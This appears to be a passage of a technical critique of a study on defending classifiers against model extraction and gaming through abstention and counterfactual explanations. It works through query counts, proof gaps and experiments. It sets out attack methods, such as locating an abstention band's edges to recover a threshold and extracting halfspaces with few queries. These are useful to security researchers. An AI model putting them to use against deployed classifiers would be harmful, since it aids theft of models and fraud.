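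Mixed rules have the same weakness. Gaikwad notes in the proof that the adversary receives a label with probability at least λ(1 − α) even inside the band. At λ = 0.9, a search based on labels takes about 1.6 times d·log(1/ε) queries rather than 14.3 times. The adversary can rely on labels when λ is above one half and on abstentions when it is below, so for any mixture it needs at most about 2.9 times d·log(1/ε) queries, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

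### Chosen queries treated as drawn ones

If such a short search works, the matching lower bound for random abstention must fail. Gaikwad constructs a hard distribution around d points that the class can label in every possible way. Each point has probability of order ε/d, and the classifiers agree on all other inputs. To reach an error of ε, the adversary must label most of the d points correctly.

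The next step in the proof is the claim that each query hits a particular one of these points with probability of order ε/d, even if the adversary chooses its queries adaptively. This is true of queries drawn from the distribution but false of chosen queries, which Gaikwad's definition allows, because an adversary can query any point whose label it wants.

Suppose d = 10, ε = 0.01 and each point carries a probability of 1%. Under 30% random abstention, an adversary that submits randomly drawn inputs needs about 230 queries to bring its expected error down to 1%. An adversary that queries the ten points directly needs about 14 queries to learn all ten labels. An adversary with a pool can do the same, because it can see the ten points in the pool and query only those.

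The construction therefore gives a lower bound of order d/ε for passive learning, but not for any kind of active learning. Hanneke and Yang's star-number lower bound for pools of natural inputs is weaker. It can still be of order 1/ε, as with the 1,000 payments on a line, but it doesn't multiply 1/ε by d. It also doesn't apply to an adversary that constructs its inputs.

For thresholds, the gap between the two rules is also small when the adversary must draw its queries under both. With δ = 0.0005 and evenly spread scores, the adversary needs about 1,000 draws on average to get its first abstention near the boundary under boundary abstention. Under random abstention, it needs about 1,400 to get its first label from the interval of length 0.001 just below b. The gap is large when the adversary can construct its queries under boundary abstention but must draw them under random abstention.

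### The band cannot be both wide and narrow

Boundary abstention blocks the gaming adversary only if δ is at least that adversary's reach, δ_G, while the theorem on fast learning requires δ to be of order ε or smaller. Both conditions can hold only if δ_G is no larger than about ε, the learning adversary's permitted error. If a fraudster has a reach of 0.1 and a learner wants a precision of 0.001, the defender needs a band about a hundred times wider than the theorem allows. Gaikwad describes the gap as unbounded as ε goes to 0, but for a fixed reach the conditions already conflict once ε falls below about δ_G.

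The abstention budget causes a similar problem. If scores are evenly spread, a band with δ = 0.005 contains 1% of the traffic. With the same budget, the random rule also withholds only 1% of answers, so the comparison doesn't apply to a defender that withholds 30%.

Gaikwad partly acknowledges this in a remark on wide bands. Once the whole remaining interval lies inside the band, the classifier abstains on every further midpoint, and the ordinary search stops with an error of up to δ. An adversary could still locate the edge of the band and then move the known distance δ to the boundary. Gaikwad does not rely on this method because it fails when δ is only approximately known or the band has no sharp edge.

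The adversary does not need to know δ if the band is symmetric. In the example with α = 0.3, the classifier abstains on a query at 0.5. The adversary then finds the lower edge near 0.487 with nine more queries and the upper edge near 0.787 with another nine. The midpoint, 0.637, estimates the threshold as precisely as ten queries would without abstention. In this example, boundary abstention nearly doubles the number of queries the learner needs and blocks the gamer completely. Random abstention raises the learner's query count by 43% and does not block either adversary for long.

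A defender can prevent the midpoint trick by choosing the band's position at random instead of centring it on b. The band can still be 0.3 wide, but to stop a fraudster with a reach of 0.1, it must contain b and extend at least 0.1 below it. An adversary that finds the band from 0.487 to 0.787 then knows only that b lies between 0.587 and 0.787. Further queries can't narrow this range, because the defender never gives a label inside the band. If every position in the range is equally likely, the adversary's best guess has a one in ten chance of being within 0.01 of b.

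For thresholds, this fixed rule, which is outside the family of mixtures, works against both adversaries on the same 30% budget. But it hides only where the boundary lies within the band. A competitor could still copy the filter's decisions on the other 70% of payments, and anyone who could lower a payment's score below 0.487 would get through.

### When abstentions reveal more than labels

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, had already studied a learner that constructs its own queries and gets some abstentions and some wrong labels. They assume that abstentions never become less likely as queries get closer to the boundary. Their algorithm repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the current interval.

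1. If the labeler answers significantly more often at an outer point than at the middle, the boundary is closer to the middle. The learner discards the quarter of the interval beyond that outer point.
2. If the labels at an outer point show clearly which side of the boundary it is on, the learner also discards a quarter.
3. Otherwise it keeps querying the same three points.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the abstention or error rates. It can use abstentions only if their rate changes with distance from the boundary. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so abstentions there don't help locate the boundary. In another, the abstention rate at x is 1 − √|x − 0.3|, so the learner can tell that it is approaching 0.3 when abstentions become more frequent.

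A gradual rise of this kind slows down a learner that gets truthful labels. At a distance of 0.001, the chance of an answer is √0.001, or 3.2%, so a single label takes about 32 attempts, compared with 1.4 under random abstention at 30%. If the chance of an answer at distance Δ is proportional to Δᵃ, the algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−a) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas with a fixed abstention rate it needs only a constant multiple of log(1/ε). However, this particular rule withholds half of all answers when scores are evenly spread.

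When labels are unreliable near the boundary, abstentions can leak a lot of information. Suppose a label at distance Δ from the boundary is wrong with probability one half minus an amount proportional to Δ, as in Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' defence, which answers each query with a randomly drawn halfspace. If the abstention rate is fixed, the learner has to average many noisy labels and needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, or a million at ε = 0.001. If the defender instead abstains at the rate 1 − √Δ, the learner can ignore the labels and needs only about 1/√ε queries, or 32, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

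Gaikwad's concern about boundary abstention is justified for such a defender, because the abstentions would undo the noise's protection. But Gaikwad's model requires every label to be truthful, and truthful labels already reveal the boundary.

### A narrow accepted range

Abstentions can also help the adversary more than truthful labels would when the classifier accepts only a narrow range. Suppose the filter accepts an interval of width 0.02 somewhere in [0,1], and the adversary doesn't know where. With labels alone, finding a score that passes takes up to about 50 queries, spaced 0.02 apart. If the defender withholds answers within 0.01 of either edge, the range that returns something other than "reject" is 0.04 wide, and about 25 queries are enough to hit it.

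Counterfactuals help far more. A query at 0 returns the lower edge of the accepted range and a query at 1 returns the upper edge, so two queries are enough whatever the range's width.

| Width of accepted range | Labels only | With abstention within 0.01 of an edge | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 50 | 2 |

The gap between labels and abstentions becomes large only when the band is much wider than the accepted range. In all three rows, the band covers the whole accepted range, so the defender sends every acceptable payment to review and accepts none. If the defender kept δ at half the width of the range, abstentions would never save more than a factor of two.

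This class does not meet the regularity assumption, because the answers along the line go from reject to accept and back to reject. Gaikwad lists axis-aligned boxes among the classes that meet it, but an interval is a one-dimensional box. The gap in query counts is therefore not established in either case, since an adversary that constructs its inputs can search on labels where the assumption holds, and the proof of fast learning from abstentions does not apply where it fails.

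The exceptions Gaikwad names are unions of unboundedly many intervals and networks built from radial basis functions, which can enclose many separate accepted regions. The right rate for these classes is an open question. In Gaikwad's tests on artificial boundaries from radial basis networks, the query count grew roughly as d/√ε.

For an adversary restricted to natural inputs, narrow intervals are harder still. Hanneke and Yang's formula gives a star number between 100 and 102 for intervals at least 0.02 wide. The hard inputs are just over 0.01 apart, so an accepted interval 0.02 wide and centred on one of them misses all the others, and the adversary may have to query every one. An adversary that can construct inputs can test two of these intervals at once by querying the point halfway between two neighbours.

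### The extraction experiments

Gaikwad tested extraction on seven two-class tasks: predicting income from census data, two image tasks (handwritten digits and clothing) and four text tasks. For the text tasks, a fixed language model first turned each text into 384 numbers. The defender's classifier and the adversary's copy were both logistic regressions in every task. The adversary sent random inputs from a pool, and Gaikwad averaged each result over 20 random seeds.

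In these experiments, the defender returned each input's label and exact counterfactual instead of using boundary abstention. Gaikwad acknowledges that this gives the adversary more information than an abstention would, and leaves tests with abstention for later work.

Gaikwad also tested ActiveThief, a published attack by Pal and colleagues, on the income task, which has 68 features. The attack uses only labels and queries the inputs on which its current copy is least certain. The figures are the rates at which the copy disagreed with the original.

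| Queries | Random inputs, labels only | ActiveThief | Random inputs, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

Gaikwad writes in the abstract that counterfactuals allow extraction with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published label-only baseline. But the 200-fold figure comes from a comparison with random label queries, on detecting positive reviews and toxic comments. On the other tasks, the reported reduction ranges from about 5-fold to 40-fold. Gaikwad reports results for ActiveThief only on the income task, where its error at 200 and 1,000 queries is three to six times as high as with counterfactuals.

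Even the gaps against random queries may be rough. For the income task, Gaikwad reports a gap of more than 25 at an error of 2%. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 1,200 queries for random labels, 400 for ActiveThief and 180 for counterfactuals, so the gap is about 7 against random labels and 2 against ActiveThief. The reported 25 matches 5,000 divided by 200, the first listed budgets at which random labels and counterfactuals fell below 2%.

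Gaikwad fitted an exponential curve to the counterfactual results on each task and took the fits to confirm the d·log(1/ε) rate. The income data do not support this over the whole range. At the fitted rate, the error should have fallen by a factor of hundreds of millions between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but it fell by a factor of about 17.

Even an exponential curve would not have confirmed the theorem. Otto and colleagues proved that a single exact counterfactual in straight-line distance reveals a halfspace. They note that their results cover logistic regression, because its probability rises steadily with a linear score. Gaikwad's defender returns this kind of counterfactual, so an adversary could have copied each of the seven classifiers perfectly after one query. The 12.4% error after five queries measures how slowly a standard training procedure uses the answers, not how much information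 they contain.

The choice of baseline also matters. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack called Autolycus, which uses explanations from the tools LIME and SHAP to choose its next query. The paper separates what the explanations reveal about the model from how much they help the attack place queries. Across six datasets, ranking the features by importance gave the attack no systematic advantage, but the cut points at which LIME divides each feature raised the copied model's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points.

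By default, though, those cut points are the quartiles of LIME's background data and have nothing to do with the model. An attacker can estimate them from its own data. Magara and colleagues built an attack that does this, spreads its queries more widely and searches for the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. It never asks for an explanation, yet on models with continuous features its copies agreed with the original 7 percentage points more often than those of Autolycus. (The attack does see class probabilities as well as labels, and it knows the type of model.)

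Gaikwad's comparison with random label queries has a similar flaw. Random inputs rarely fall near the boundary, while every counterfactual supplies a point on it. An adversary that sees only labels can find such points by binary search between an accepted and a rejected input. In experiments that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite, an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues learned a halfspace over d features to a geometric error of ε with roughly 2d·log(1/ε) label queries on inputs it constructed. Gaikwad did not test such an attack and says that a comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack, a well-known label-only method, remains to be done.

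### The gaming experiment

Gaikwad did test abstention against gaming, on the income task and on a task of recognising questions that ask for a number. The simulated attacker knew the boundary and submitted up to 50 acceptable inputs within a distance δ_G of it. Over 200 trials on each task, the attacker's success rate was 1.000 both without abstention and with random abstention at 30%, and 0.000 with boundary abstention.

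These results follow almost directly from the set-up. The defender set δ equal to δ_G, so it withheld the answer to every input the attacker was allowed to try. Under random abstention, the attacker failed only if the defender withheld all 50 answers, which had probability 0.3⁵⁰.

The two rules also withheld answers at very different rates. Gaikwad set δ_G so that 90% of the pool lay within that distance of the boundary. Boundary abstention therefore withheld the answers to about 90% of ordinary inputs, three times as many as random abstention did. Random abstention would have failed even at a 90% rate, because an attacker with 50 attempts would still have succeeded 99.5% of the time.
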